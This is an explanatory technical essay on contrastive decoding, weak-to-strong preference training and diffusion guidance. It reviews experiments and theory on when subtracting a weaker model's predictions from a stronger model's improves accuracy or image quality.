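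### What the plausibility cut-off fixes

Li and colleagues' filter, often called a plausibility cut-off, drops every token whose expert probability is below a tenth of the expert's top probability. This blocks nonsense tokens and also keeps the contrast from overturning easy decisions. For example, GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into two pieces, and after the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99. The contrast for the correct piece is therefore almost zero, lower than for many bad continuations. But no other continuation can reach a tenth of 0.99, so only the correct piece remains.

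The cut-off also corrects the verdict on the essay that deserves a pass. The seniors gave a pass 75%, and a tenth of that is 7.5%, so a distinction, at 5%, drops out. Of the two remaining verdicts, a pass has the larger ratio, so every λ gives the right answer. But if the seniors had given a pass 73%, a distinction 8% and a fail 19%, the distinction would survive the cut-off and overtake the pass at λ of about 1.2. "Invertebrates" causes trouble for the same reason, because the expert gives it enough probability to survive the cut-off.

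A stricter cut-off would remove more such answers, but Chang and colleagues point out that it also makes generated text less varied. And if the expert gives the truth less than a tenth of the probability of its most probable answer, the cut-off removes the truth. The contrast can therefore correct an error only when the expert already gives the truth at least that much probability.

The cut-off can produce gains that people credit to the contrast. Many experiments sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, and removing the unlikely ones brings the output closer to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested this on three models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.9 with plain sampling, 80.6 with the cut-off and no contrast,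 and 83.6 with greedy decoding. When describing images, the models also invented fewer objects with greedy decoding than with any of the contrastive methods.

That explanation doesn't cover the mathematics results of O'Brien and Lewis. They used greedy decoding with and without the contrast. The cut-off alone would not have changed those answers, because it never removes the most likely token. When they sampled instead, the cut-off alone improved single answers, but only the full contrast improved a majority vote over many answers.

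### Fitting curves instead of lines

Chang and colleagues address obvious blindness by also using models between the novice and the expert in size and fitting a curve that levels off. In the earlier example of the essay with three verdicts, a middle source might give a pass 70%, a distinction 3.7% and a fail 26.3%. Each probability then changes half as much from the middle source to the expert as from the novice to the middle source. If the changes keep halving, the probabilities settle at 80%, 6.3% and 13.7%, and a pass remains by far the most likely verdict.

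Their method, Asymptotic Probability Decoding, does this for each likely next token with the curve

probability = limit + a × e^(−b × (log size − d))

The limit is the probability for an infinitely large model, and a, b and d set the shape of the curve. For tokens that become more likely as models get larger, the method fits the curve to 1 minus the probability. Running every model in the family for each token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues retrained the smallest one on only 1.6% of Wikipedia. The ordinary contrast between the expert and this retrained novice gives approximately the fitted limits.

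The clearest evidence for their diagnosis comes from science questions that they asked with and without relevant facts in the prompt. Lower perplexity is better.

| | Pythia 6.9B | Ordinary contrast | Fitted curves | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| Question with facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |

The ordinary contrast and the fitted curves did equally well without the facts. Adding the facts made the questions easier. The ordinary contrast then hardly helped, but the fitted curves still brought a clear gain, as obvious blindness predicts.

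Fitted curves also made generated text somewhat more accurate. Chang and colleagues measured the share of named people, places and other entities in the text that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. At similar levels of variety, this share fell from 42.2% with the ordinary contrast to 41.1% with fitted curves for Pythia, and from 38.2% to 34.1% for OPT. Severe repetition became more common but stayed below 4%. Text was less accurate when they fitted the same kind of curve to logits instead of probabilities, which is further evidence against log-probabilities being linear in skill.

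The fitted curves don't always do better than the ordinary contrast. With OPT, they answered 69.5% of commonsense questions correctly, while the ordinary contrast answered 70.7%. For every question set, Chang and colleagues reported each method's score at the strength that did best on those same questions, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better extrapolation. When they fitted the curves directly as the model answered, without retraining the novice, perplexity was barely better than the expert's and sometimes worse. They attribute this to noise in the individual curves, which retraining would smooth out, but retraining may also have helped in other ways.

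### Which tasks gained and which lost

The task results from 2023 suggest that a single strength does not suit every kind of question. O'Brien and Lewis used a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters as the expert and one with 1.5 billion as the novice. These are their scores with no contrast and at λ = 0.5:

| Task | Expert alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (ASDiv) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
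| Algebra with answer options (AQuA) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Bare arithmetic | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.1 | 59.5 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 77.5 | 77.1 |
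| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 60.0 | 57.8 |

The contrast seems to have helped the model plan a solution but not calculate it. O'Brien and Lewis read through 100 grade-school mathematics problems and found that contrast reduced misunderstandings from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but raised arithmetic slips from 4 to 8. These numbers are small, but they fit the finding that the contrast gave no consistent improvement when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. Obvious blindness may explain some of the losses, since small models already get many simple sums and common facts right, but nobody tested this.

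The choice of novice mattered as much as the task. The expert alone scored 51.0% on grade-school mathematics. Subtracting the predictions of a fully trained model with 7 billion parameters lowered the score to 49.9%, while subtracting those of a copy saved a tenth of the way through that model's training raised it to 57.0%.

However, a small or barely trained novice is not always best. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) tested a Llama-2 model given extra training for the same kind of mathematics. The model scored 27.1% alone, 28.4% with a smaller novice, and 33.1% with a novice of its own size that had also received such training. If log-probabilities were linear in one kind of skill, changing the novice would only change which λ works best. The results suggest that novices also differ from the expert in different ways.

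### Tests on newer models

The most direct test of linearity so far uses training time in place of skill. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It tracks the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of reasoning texts written by the original model as training goes on. It then fits a straight line to each token's log-probabilities and computes R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

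Most R² values were near 0.8, and typical values stayed above 0.7 across 13 setups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues argue that this linearity comes from the noisy reward. Because the reward depends only on whether the final answer was right, they say, rare patterns average out and training keeps moving the model in the same few directions. Ordinary training on example answers was much less linear. The typical R² for the model's weights was about 0.4, and it rose to nearly 0.6 when they added artificial noise.

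They also extrapolated the logits from two saved copies of the model and compared the result with the model that training had actually produced:

| Benchmark | Trained model | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 41.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9% | 19.8% |

This is good evidence that a moderate step can work when expert and novice come from the same training run. It is weaker evidence that log-probabilities are linear in skill, because R² can be high even when the true curve bends sharply. Suppose a log-probability approaches a ceiling exponentially and has covered 95% of the distance by the time the expert is saved. A straight line still fits that stretch with an R² of 0.88. If the novice is the model at the start of that stretch, λ = 1 would predict a second gain as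 large as the first, but the real gain would be about a twentieth of that.

Large extrapolations did fail when Wang and colleagues extrapolated the model's weights instead of its logits. They used copies saved at training steps 0 and 300. Accuracy peaked when they aimed for step 900 (λ = 2) and fell beyond it. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated slopes, whose effect grows with the distance extrapolated.

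*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast only where the model's predictions are uncertain, which keeps it away from obvious answers. The novice is the same model given a version of its own reasoning with the highest-confidence words blanked out. The method improved accuracy on competition mathematics by about 3 to 5% for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison was with ordinary sampling, so part of the gain could again come from choosing likelier tokens. These results provide little evidence about linearity, because a model with gaps in its text is not a less skilled model in the sense of the theorem.

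Finally, the formula magnifies any mistake in the predictions that go into it, even if the log-linear model is exactly right. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, show that if we only have estimates of the two sources' log-probabilities, the error in the extrapolated value, before renormalising, is

(1 + λ) × (error in the expert estimate) − λ × (error in the novice estimate)

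They tested this with small networks trained to approximate the expert and the novice separately. The two approximations combined were closer to the true contrast than the approximate expert alone at only 32% to 40% of positions. One reason is that the true contrast is usually small. At 81% of positions in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the expert's and novice's probabilities for the contrast's top-ranked token differed by a factor of less than 2.7.

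The exam board is in a similar position, because its model only estimates what seniors and juniors would say. If the model overestimates the seniors' log-odds of a pass by 0.2 and underestimates the juniors' by 0.2, the error at λ = 1 is 0.6. If it overestimates both by 0.2, the error stays at 0.2 for any λ.

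## Pushing a separate student along the contrast

In the previous sections, the expert's own prediction was the starting point. The same contrast can also push a third model, the student:

new student = old student + λ × (expert − novice)

The student may already be better than both sources. For example, an exam board could take a grading model that outperforms its senior graders and train it to prefer senior graders' verdicts to junior ones.

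An expert that pushes itself along the contrast needs a novice that exaggerates the expert's errors. Whether pushing a separate student helps depends on how the expert's and novice's errors relate to the student's own.

### A classifier that learns from disagreements

Geng and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that uses logistic regression, here to pass or fail essays. The classifier takes a list of numbers describing each essay, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The essay passes if the total is positive. One list of weights gives the correct verdict on every essay. If the numbers vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a classifier's error rate is the angle between its weights and the correct ones, divided by 180°. A classifier with 80% accuracy is 36° off, one with 70% is 54° off, and one with 60% is 72° off. A classifier that is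 90° off does no better than a coin toss.

Training raises the probability the student gives to the expert's verdict and lowers the probability it gives to the novice's. When the expert and novice agree, these changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, the student's weights move in a straight line, in the direction of the expert's weights minus the novice's after both weight vectors are scaled to length 1.

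Each scaled list has a part that points along the correct weights and a sideways part, which is its error. The length of the first part is the classifier's alignment, which equals the cosine of the angle between the list and the correct weights. Alignment is 0.81 for a classifier with 80% accuracy, 0.59 for one with 70% and 0.31 for one with 60%. Subtracting a 60% novice's list from a 70% expert's therefore leaves 0.28 in the correct direction.

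Because the sideways parts can outweigh this gain, as in the earlier example with two weights, the student improves at first only if

(expert's alignment − novice's alignment) × (1 − student's alignment²) − student's alignment × overlap > 0

Geng and colleagues call this Condition C1. Its first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the two sources and shrinks to zero as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how much the contrast's sideways part points in the direction of the student's existing errors. A positive overlap makes those errors worse, and a negative one corrects some of them.

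For a student with 80% accuracy, an expert with 70% and a novice with 60%, the useful signal is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. If the novice's error is unrelated to the student's, the contrast helps as long as the correlation between the expert's error and the student's is below 0.25. Correlation here means the cosine of the angle between two sideways parts.

### Why many dimensions help, and why training must stop

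With very many weights, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of a 70% source and a 60% source improve the 80% student. This bound is conservative, since a normal approximation suggests that 100 weights are enough for about 95% of such pairs to help.

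The weak point is the assumption of a random draw. Models that learn from similar text make many of the same mistakes, as the earlier figures on language models show, and having many weights does not separate errors that share a cause.

Even when the errors are unrelated, pushing the student too far lowers its accuracy. A larger step increases both the useful part of the push and the sideways part, and the sideways part is much longer. The next table gives accuracy after a step of size λ when all errors are unrelated. The last column shows an 80% expert pushed away from a 70% novice.

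| λ | 80% student, sources at 70% and 60% | 80% expert, novice at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| No limit | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The student gains at most 0.2 percentage points. This gain is gone by λ = 0.16, and with unlimited training the student ends up worse than the novice. In the proof, training stops at about a fifth of the best distance, so the proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one.

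### When the student is the expert

Condition C1 also covers an expert that pushes itself. Write a for the expert's angle, b for the novice's and ρ for the correlation of their errors. The sideways parts have lengths sin a and sin b, so the overlap is sin² a − ρ sin a sin b. The condition becomes

(cos a − cos b) sin² a − cos a (sin² a − ρ sin a sin b) > 0

The two cos a sin² a terms cancel. Dividing what remains by sin a cos a sin b, which is positive for an expert better than chance, leaves

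ρ > tan a ÷ tan b

For an expert with 80% accuracy, the correlation must exceed 0.73 if the novice has 75% accuracy, 0.53 if the novice has 70%, and 0.24 if the novice has 60%. These thresholds apply the earlier rule that ρk must exceed 1, where the error ratio k is tan b ÷ tan a.

As long as the novice is better than chance, the threshold is above zero, so an expert that extrapolates from itself always gets worse when its errors are unrelated to the novice's. It starts with its own error, and each step along the contrast adds more of it. A separate student doesn't start with that error, so the same contrast can improve the student even when it makes the expert worse.

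However, other methods work better than the contrast for a student with unrelated errors. A small step toward the expert alone would give the student about twice as much useful signal, because subtracting the novice also removes some truth. The best positively weighted sum of all three lists of weights would reach 82.1%, compared with 80.2% for the contrast.

The contrast is especially useful when the student, expert and novice share errors. Suppose the expert's and the novice's errors each have a correlation of 0.6 with the student's. A small step toward the expert then makes the student worse, because it adds too much of the shared error. The contrast still helps, because the novice has more of that error than the expert, so subtracting the novice's predictions removes more of it than the expert's predictions add.

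### Weak answers that improve a stronger language model

Geng and colleagues found that imitating a set of answers can harm a model even when learning to prefer them to worse ones helps it. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Their first test trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from older chatbots. Imitating the better answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it with DPO to prefer them to the worse answers raised the score to 64.5. Errors shared by both sets of answers would explain this result, but it would also occur if imitation hurt simply because it pulls a model all the way toward its source.

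The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks. For about 265,000 prompts, a small model wrote the chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer, and nobody checked which was better.

| Chosen over rejected | Expert's own score | Novice's own score | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
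| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |

The best pair averaged 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models to write the answers and on GPT-4o to rank them. Scores on competition mathematics rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but scores on recall of obscure facts rose only from 29.6 to 31.7. Over a third of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model's preferences between answers determine the score, so the average only partly measures truth.

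In one experiment, the student was also the expert. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it with the preference reversed lowered the score to 63.2. The 0.4 gain is small, but under the derivation above, a gain is possible only if the two models' errors are related, as one would expect for models in the same family.

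Another experiment shows how far a student can overshoot. Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. After training, it wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. The training pairs favored more headings but included no information about how many were enough.

### How large should the gap be?

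Geng and colleagues studied the gap between expert and novice by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average gap in score up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the expert was about as good as the student, a better expert added little.

When the 72B model supplied the chosen answers and either the 32B or the 14B model supplied the rejected ones, the student scored lower after training than before. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers dropped. Geng and colleagues suspect that because both models were far better than the student, pushing it away from the "novice" model's answers taught it to avoid good answers. The logistic-regression theorem doesn't predict this, because it considers only the direction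 of the contrast.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired a fixed 3B novice with increasingly capable experts to train a student, Nemotron-8B, on mathematical reasoning. As the gap between expert and novice widened, the student's results hardly changed in mathematics but steadily improved in science and programming, which the training problems did not cover. The researchers suggest that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much.

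Their other result fits less well with the idea that the contrast points toward truth. They paired right and wrong solutions by the same model in all four possible ways. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones worked best, raising the mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but every other combination also helped, even preferring wrong solutions to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. That may be true, but wrong solutions should on average contain worse reasoning, so some of the gain probably comes from preference training itself. When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs, however, the score fell.

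### Habits that come along with the answers

An expert and a novice differ in more than accuracy, and the student can learn any difference between them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how easily a single habit gives away which answer is the chosen one. If the two models write independently, the share of pairs that someone could sort correctly from one habit alone is

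½ + ½ × (difference between the two models' rates of that habit)

If the expert uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the novice in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 80% of the time. This clue is a sideways part in the terms of Condition C1, and it doesn't average out with more data from the same pair.

The clues were strong in practice. The larger model's answer was longer in about 82% of Qwen pairs and 87% of Gemma pairs. The OLMo pairs showed no length bias, but in grade-school mathematics a simple classifier could still separate chosen from rejected answers fairly well by their formatting, and for another pair it did so perfectly.

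Curci and colleagues also found much less benefit from single pairs than Geng and colleagues had. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, which averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training on answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised this by 4.8 points, while training on answers from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues had raised the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single Qwen pair, matching the result from judge-ranked data. The two teams used different students, pairs and benchmarks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

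When the answers came from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average gain improved for three of the four students. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results remained well below those with judge-ranked data.

The stronger model in a pair is sometimes worse on a trait that matters. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B version to talk into answering harmful requests. After Geng and colleagues trained a student to prefer the 3B model's answers, it resisted such attempts 74.7% of the time, down from 90.1%. They suggest that the contrast pointed the wrong way on this trait. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pair also lowered the student's resistance, to 82.0%, even though the Llama 3B model resists better than its 1B novice. The prompts, which all the datasets shared, may also have contributed.

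### Combining several contrasts

Combining contrasts from different pairs should help if the pairs have unrelated errors. In the classifier model, adding ten such contrasts multiplies the useful part by ten but the sideways part by only about three. The 80% student could then reach 81.7% with ten pairs of 70% and 60% sources, and 88.4% with a hundred.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They trained a separate set of weight changes on each pair and merged the sets. Merging the sets from three pairs raised the average score on reasoning tests by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair. Merging four raised the average score on search tasks by 7.3 points, 4.3 more than the best single pair.

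In the classifier model, training on all the pairs at once would give the same result as adding up the separate changes, because each update is independent of the student's current weights. But training the language model Qwen3-8B on the mixed data did worse than training it on the best single pair, and training it on one pair after another left it below its starting score.

### Using what preference training changed

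The expert can also be a model that has had preference training, and the novice the same model before that training. Under the usual theory of preference training, an answer's log-probability after training minus its log-probability before is proportional to the answer's reward, up to an added constant. Researchers call this difference an implicit reward.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* first trains a larger student to imitate text generated from this difference in a 3B model, then trains it to prefer that text to its own answers. The entries are average win rates on two tests in which GPT-4 compares answers.

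| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the trained 3B model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitating its contrastive text | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The second and third rows show the effect of the contrast most directly, because both students only imitated a 3B model. Moderate strengths worked best, and the settings for the two 3B models correspond to λ = 1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. Gains were larger when the weak model was closer in size to the student, though this gap is different from the one between expert and novice. The weak model didn't have to come from the student's family, since Qwen2.5-7B still reached 51.7 with a Llama model as the source.

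These gains are in how much a judge likes the answers. The students barely changed on tests with right and wrong answers. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B went from 50.2 to 50.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and from 80.4 to 80.2 on grade-school mathematics. A contrast moves a student toward whatever separates its two sources, which in this case was preference.

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, transferred the idea to image generators without training the student at all. Their generators turn random noise into a picture over many steps, and at each step a network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the picture. Their method, AlignGraft, changes that prediction to

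student's velocity + w × (trained small model's velocity − untrained small model's velocity)

where w plays the part of λ. They prove that for a given noise level this is the same as multiplying the student's probabilities by the ratio of the small models' probabilities, raised to the power w. Applying it at every step is still an approximation for the finished picture. All three models must represent images in the same way and add noise in the same way, and the small models must be reliable on the kinds of picture the student produces.

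In one test, the small models had 2.5 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. One small model had been trained with a reward for showing the requested objects in the right number and position. With w = 2, the student's score on this task rose from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the trained small model's 0.93. The student's score for position alone rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The method also worked across a much larger difference in size, from a 1.3B video model to a 14B one. The guided 14B model scored higher than the trained small model on the reward used to train the small model.

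A small pair can therefore be enough if it has learned what the student lacks. If training changed nothing in the pair, the difference is zero and the student stays as it was. Raising w exaggerates whatever the training changed. As w increased, most scores rose to a peak and then fell, and the scores for preference and composition were best when w was between about 2 and 4. At higher strengths, the contrast from a model trained on people's preferences produced gaudy, oversaturated colors, and the contrast from a model trained for correct objects and positions put the objects on plain white backgrounds.

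## Experiments with image generators: does subtracting a weaker model correct errors?

Autoguidance improves an image generator by guiding it with a weaker version of itself. Karras and colleagues, who introduced the method, argued that it works because the weaker model makes the same mistakes, only larger, which is also the argument behind the first check. Image generators allow unusually direct tests of this explanation, because researchers can damage a model in a controlled way and measure how far its predictions are from their target.

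### What the model predicts and how researchers score the result

To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to a real image and teach a network to predict the original with as little squared error as possible. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by probability. When there is a lot of noise, this average is blurry because very different images are still possible. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, moves a short way toward the predicted average, and predicts again from the slightly cleaner result.

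At each step, guidance replaces the expert's prediction with the extrapolated one. The weights below are w = 1 + λ, so w = 1 uses only the expert's prediction, and a w between 0 and 1 takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions.

A generated image has no single correct answer to compare it with, so researchers score large collections of images instead. The usual score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), measures how far a collection of generated images is from a collection of real ones, and lower is better. To calculate it, researchers pass both collections through an image-recognition network and compare the average and spread of the features that the network computes. Strange-looking images raise the FID, but so do realistic images that are too much alike.

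### Matched and mismatched damage

Training penalises a model severely for giving almost no probability to an image in the training data. Karras and colleagues argue that a model of limited size therefore spreads its probability too widely, and so produces some strange images. A weaker model should spread its probability even more widely in the same places, so subtracting its prediction from the stronger model's should give a direction back toward realistic images.

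One experiment tested whether the expert's and novice's errors have to match. Both were damaged copies of the same good model (FID 2.56). The damage was either dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units, or extra noise in the input. When both copies had the same kind of damage, the novice had twice as much.

| Damage | Expert's FID | Novice's FID | Best FID with guidance | Best w |
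|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in both (5% and 10%) | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Input noise in both (10% and 20% more) | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| Dropout in one, input noise in the other | as above | as above | no improvement | 1 |

Guidance undid essentially all the harm when the expert and novice had the same kind of damage. When the kinds of damage differed, no guidance strength helped, even though the novice was still much worse than the expert.

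The details also fit the scaled-error account. If twice the damage causes twice the error, the exact-copy rule gives λ = 1, or w = 2, which is close to the best weights in the table. Guidance brought the FID back to that of the undamaged model but no lower. The undamaged model's own errors are present in both damaged copies, so the subtraction can't remove them.

Guidance also worked on models with no artificial damage. The same expert, EDM2-S, improved from 2.56 to 1.34 when the novice was a smaller model with a sixteenth of the training. A novice of the expert's size with the shorter training gave 1.51, and a smaller novice with the full training gave 2.13, so most of the benefit came from undertraining the novice.

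Subtracting several other kinds of novice brought no benefit. These included a novice trained on less data, an artificially damaged copy of an undamaged expert, and a lower-precision copy of an expert whose numbers were already stored at reduced precision.

Both models in the precision experiment had the same kind of damage. A likely reason for the result is that coarser rounding doesn't produce a larger copy of the finer rounding error. Rounding 13.4 and 13.6 to whole numbers gives errors of −0.4 and +0.4, while rounding them to the nearest ten gives −3.4 and −3.6. The coarse errors are larger, but their direction doesn't predict the direction of the fine ones.

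### Better pictures from less accurate predictions

Karras and colleagues judged these experiments by FID, which doesn't show whether each prediction came closer to its target. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues measured this in *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) by adding noise to real images and comparing the guided predictions with the originals. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published weight of 4.5 raised the squared error at every step, by up to a factor of four. For most of the models they tested, the weight with the lowest error was at or below 1.

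Many of these models use classifier-free guidance, in which the novice is the same network without the text prompt or category label. That novice lacks information as well as skill, so comparing it with the expert isn't a clean test of the scaled-error account. But Backour and colleagues also tested an autoguidance pair from Karras and colleagues' work, with EDM2-S as the expert and the smaller EDM2-XS as the novice. Nobody can calculate the exact target for real images, so they used a much larger model's predictions instead.

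The guided prediction was closest to this target at w = 0.75, which averages the two predictions with three quarters of the weight on the expert and a quarter on the novice. The FID at that weight was 1.4 times its best value. The FID was best at w = 1.7, where the guided prediction's squared distance from the target was 2.1 to 2.5 times the expert's and also greater than the novice's.

Extrapolation did not lower squared error here because that requires an error slope above 1, and the novice repeated only about 0.6 of the expert's error while adding errors of its own. The stand-in for the truth is imperfect, but if its errors are unrelated to those of the two models, they push the measured slope toward 1, so the true slope would be even lower. With the average of three models as the stand-in, the measured slopes were between 0.29 and 0.54.

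Backour and colleagues found one exception. Image generators often use network weights averaged over the later part of training. When the novice came from the expert's own training run and differed only in averaging over a longer stretch, its errors matched the expert's well enough that a subtraction weight above 1 reduced the error.

### Restoring the missing variance

To explain why the pictures get better when the predictions get worse, Backour and colleagues start from the fact that averages vary less than the things they average. Suppose the true marks for a set of essays have a variance of 9, and the information available to an exam board's model accounts for 5 of that. The model's most accurate possible predictions then have a variance of 5 and an average squared error of 4. If the board adds random variation with a variance of 4, the predicted marks become as spread out as the true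 ones, but the squared error doubles to 8. Someone who compared the two sets of marks only as a whole, rather than essay by essay, would call this an improvement.

On this account, guidance does something similar for images. A model is trained on only a limited number of examples relevant to any noisy image, so its prediction differs from the ideal average by a partly random error. This error is larger for a weaker model and tends to lie in the directions in which the possible clean images differ. Backour and colleagues observed this pattern when they retrained small networks on simple two-dimensional data, 1,024 times for each training-set size. The difference between two models' predictions would then contain the right kind of variation, and a large w would amplify it to the right size.

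Their simplified model treats each prediction as an average over a number of examples, m₁ for the expert and m₀ for the novice. If the two sets of examples are independent, the variance of the guided prediction, as a fraction of the variance among the possible clean images, is

w²/m₁ + (1 − w)²/m₀

With m₁ = 20 and m₀ = 10, this is smallest at w = 0.67, where the prediction is most accurate. It reaches 1 at w = 3.2, which restores the full variance. As in the experiments, the most accurate weight is far from the weight that restores the full variance.

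The added variation has to suit the particular image. Backour and colleagues added the right amount of random noise to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's predictions without regard to the input. The score worsened from 389 to 422 on a distance like FID that uses a newer recognition network, DINOv2. Noise with the overall pattern of variation in real images worsened it to 464. Guidance that restored the same amount of variance improved the score to 224.

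The practical rule is to choose the w at which the guided predictions vary as much as real images do. It needs a few hundred real examples and no generated ones. Applied to eleven published models that use classifier-free guidance, it came close to most of the weights their developers recommend. These are some of them:

| Model | Output | Predicted w | Published w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | images | 7.44 | 7.5 |
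| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | images | 4.14 | 4.5 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | images | 4.74 | 4.0 |
| Wan2.1 | video | 4.40 | 5.0 |
| CogVideoX-2B | video | 6.22 | 6.0 |
| Stable Audio Open | music | 7.88 | 7.0 |

The median miss across all eleven was 12%, which is impressive for a rule that nobody tuned to each model. The error-correction explanation yields no comparable prediction. The close match depends partly on how the noise levels are combined into a single weight, since two other methods missed by 19% and 24%. Developers also rarely document how they chose the published weights.

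Backour and colleagues suspect that developers chose their weights by eye. In an informal test, 41 volunteers preferred images made with the predicted weight of 4.14 to those made with the FID-optimal weight of 1.6 in 75% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

### Models that improve when pushed away from each other

The variance formula has a second solution. In the case with 20 and 10 examples, w = −1.9 also restores the full variance, which means starting from the novice and pushing it away from the expert. If guidance works by restoring variance, this should sometimes help too.

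Backour and colleagues tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, two generators that represent images in the same way but learned from different pictures. Pushing either model's predictions away from the other's improved its FID, while every mixture of the two had a worse FID than either model alone. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

Even two models that differed only in their random training seed could each improve when guided by the other. The gain disappeared when each model's weights were averaged over a longer stretch of training, and guidance with the shorter averages never beat the longer averages without guidance. This suggests that the gain depended on random variation left over from training. Not every pair improves in both directions, and Backour and colleagues don't know what distinguishes the pairs that do.

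Lower squared error can't explain both gains. Pushing model A away from model B lowers A's squared error only if the slope ρk is above 1. For pushing B away from A, the slope is ρ/k. The product of the two slopes is ρ², which is never more than 1, so they can't both be above 1. On any given set of inputs, at least one of the two pushes therefore fails to lower squared error.

### How much of the error-correction account survives?

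The corruption experiment still shows that guidance can cancel a scaled-up error when there is one, and that a novice much worse than the expert isn't necessarily useful. But Karras and colleagues built the scaled-up errors into those models, so the experiment doesn't show that real pairs have them. The measured slope of 0.6 is direct evidence that one of the best-known pairs doesn't.

Variance matching failed badly on autoguidance. For EDM2-XXL, the largest model in the family, the rule gave w = 9.45, while a search for the best FID had given 2.05. At the higher weight, the FID rose from 4.4 to 30.2. Backour and colleagues reply that FID does not necessarily match what people prefer. However, they ran no preference test on these images, and the share of generated images that resembled real ones fell from 75% to 43%. The rule predicted weights successfully only for classifier-free guidance,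 where their account leaves out any effect of the prompt.

Some experiments measured accuracy on real images with added noise. During generation, however, a model works from its own unfinished picture, which may already contain mistakes, and guidance might correct errors that appear only then. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) used the training images to calculate the ideal direction at each step of generation, and found that guidance brought the model's predictions closer to it. Classifier-free guidance helped mostly in the early, noisy steps and autoguidance in the later ones.

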